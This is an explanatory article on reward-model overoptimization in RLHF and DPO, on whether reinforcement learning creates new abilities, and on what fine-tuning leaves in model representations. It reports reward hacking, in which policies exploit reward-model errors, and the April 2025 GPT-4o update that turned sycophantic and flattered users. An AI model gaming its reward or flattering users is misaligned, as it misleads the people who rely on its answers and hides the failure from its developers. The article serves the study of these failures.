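$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every gain would be real. This makes progress slower but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, and the model may then keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

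Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_g$, so the true reward reached a higher peak. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less.

A KL penalty made the true reward level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that best-of-$n$ achieved the same improvement as reinforcement learning at a much smaller KL divergence, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization when the methods differ. Matching runs by KL divergence is safer when comparing learning rates within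 one method.

Later studies found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) tested DPO and two related methods. Quality often began to fall before training had finished one pass over the data, and the formula that describes this pattern in reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods. DPO's log-ratios are a reward learned from a finite set of comparisons, so, like a separate reward model, they contain errors that training can amplify.

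In Tang and colleagues' experiments, online training usually gave better answers than offline training at the same KL divergence, so a curve measured with one source of training answers can't be used to predict how much training is safe with another. Practitioners see the general pattern too, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a set of course notes. Runs look healthy because the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

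### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The gold-model experiments leave out a second kind of error, a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. Even if a reward model predicts users' ratings perfectly, a policy trained with it can learn to flatter users.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable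 answers. Offline evaluations and small-scale user tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

A small change in how much each signal counts can have a large effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8, and the reference model gives both equally often. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policies are:

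| Weight on user ratings | Reward of the honest reply | Reward of the flattering reply | Share of honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 27% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published no reward weights. It also published no training runs that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. They can't tell whether the policy exploited errors in a reward model or correctly learned a reward that favoured flattery. Stopping training earlier could have avoided much of the problem in the first case, but in the second the model would have moved toward flattery from the start. The episode confirms that this failure can occur in a deployed system and get past the developer's usual tests.

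### New behaviour or sharper old behaviour

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew. On this evidence, training mainly makes existing solutions easier to sample.

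Two problems are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second:

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@$k$ | Trained model, average pass@$k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants one answer, but it has lost a solution that the base model could sometimes find. The proofs about coverage collapse describe one way rising reward can cause such a loss.

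Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the limit comes from sparse rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself. They trained models to produce one particular film quotation, or to solve one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. The sparse reward counted only complete success (for the quotation, with a deduction for extra text). The dense reward gave partial credit, for similarity to the quotation or for each of five steps in the solution. The researchers also fine-tuned some models against the target beforehand, to suppress it:

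| Model and task | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model after suppression | 0% | 0% | 0% |

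The rise from 3.9% to 92.2% shows how much partial credit can help. Clay and colleagues also report that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions different from the one used for fine-tuning. They conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

By the paper's own measure of success, its results contradict those of Yue and colleagues less directly than it suggests. The untrained model had already solved the AIME problem in 5 of 128 attempts, so it could already solve the problem by the pass@$k$ standard. Every model that started with no observed successes still had none after training. The results do show that a sparse reward can fail to sharpen even a behaviour that the model can already produce.

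The final probability depends on more than the starting probability. Under the sparse reward, one model went from 3.5% to 99.9%, while another went from 3.9% to 10.2%. The models and tasks both differed, so the cause is unclear, but it seems unlikely that a single threshold determines whether the starting probability is high enough.

The suppressed AIME model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6, although it never gave the correct answer, 117. The five steps together earn exactly 0.6, and so does the wrong answer 118, which comes from counting one solution twice. The model may have stopped improving once it received partial credit, as Shang and colleagues' theory allows.

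These dense rewards also required someone to know the target in advance, and the tests used the same quotation or problem as the training. A reward model trained on human preferences gives graded scores to any answer, so its rewards are less sparse, but the scores become unreliable as the policy moves away from familiar answers. The experiments therefore can't show that RLHF would reach new behaviour in the same way.

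Experiments with random rewards provide further evidence that training can sharpen existing behaviour. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that such rewards can improve Qwen models at mathematics. Clay and colleagues reproduced this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts. When they used 10,000 varied prompts instead, entropy jumped, and accuracy barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and fell on another. An OLMo 3 model trained on 100 mathematics prompts became slightly more certain, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%.

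A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. It also produces no policy gradient on average, so sampling noise or details of the optimizer must have caused the changes. Clay and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the breadth of the prompts. But the 100 prompts also came up far more often during training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of breadth and repetition.

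### What training leaves inside the model

A model that has lost a piece of information can produce the same outputs as one that has stopped using it. Li and colleagues could tell the difference in their small networks because they knew exactly what each network should have inferred from an artificial sequence. After training, they checked whether a linear probe could still recover the second hidden variable, which the reward ignored, from the activations. They also checked whether changing that variable altered the network's choice, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for.

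Here, information is "erased" if a probe can no longer recover it, "rerouted" if it remains but no longer affects the model's choice, and "rescaled" if it is still present and in use but accounts for less of the variance. Supervised fine-tuning mostly rerouted information. The part relevant to the next token stayed 98% as recoverable as before, but the choice largely stopped depending on it, which did not happen under a KL penalty. In some runs, the information's share of the variance fell a thousandfold, but a probe could still recover it.

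Erasing information required much stronger pressure. Li and colleagues applied heavy weight decay, which shrinks parameters at every step, for 50,000 steps. Under this weight decay, supervised fine-tuning preserved about 1% or less of the information that affected neither the reward nor the next token, while a policy with a KL penalty kept 64%.

Rescaled information can still be hard to use. When the researchers froze the trained networks and fitted a new output layer to a task that needed the second variable, the less variance that variable had kept, the longer learning took. When the variance had been reduced two-hundredfold, a network that still encoded the variable learned the new task no faster than an untrained one. With limited training, such a model would appear to have forgotten the variable, even though a probe could still detect it.

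When the small transformers were trained without a KL penalty, sharing parameters across contexts changed how the gap between equally good answers grew. At first, the model's existing preference among equally rewarded tokens grew stronger in each context, as it does in a policy with separate logits. Then the preferences in all contexts shifted toward the same token, whatever they had been originally. This collapse also occurred with the exact gradient, so sampling noise wasn't the cause. Training only the output layer prevented it, which suggests that the collapse comes from training the lower layers. Tomihari's sharpening argument leaves out those layers' contribution to the kernel.

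Pretrained language models behaved differently. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO to choose a letter from the right class, rewarding every letter in that class equally. Without a penalty, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters grew by a factor of ten to twenty, enough to turn a 2-to-1 preference into one of at least 1,000 to 1. Still, no run collapsed onto the same letter for all contexts. The researchers don't know why the two kinds of model behave differently, and they haven't measured either effect in training on natural tasks.

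With a penalty, the log-odds first overshot and then returned to the base model's values, as the three-answer policy predicts. The return took up to 1,000 steps when $\beta$ was at least 0.3. At $\beta = 0.04$, it finished within 10,000 steps in the one run that the researchers continued.
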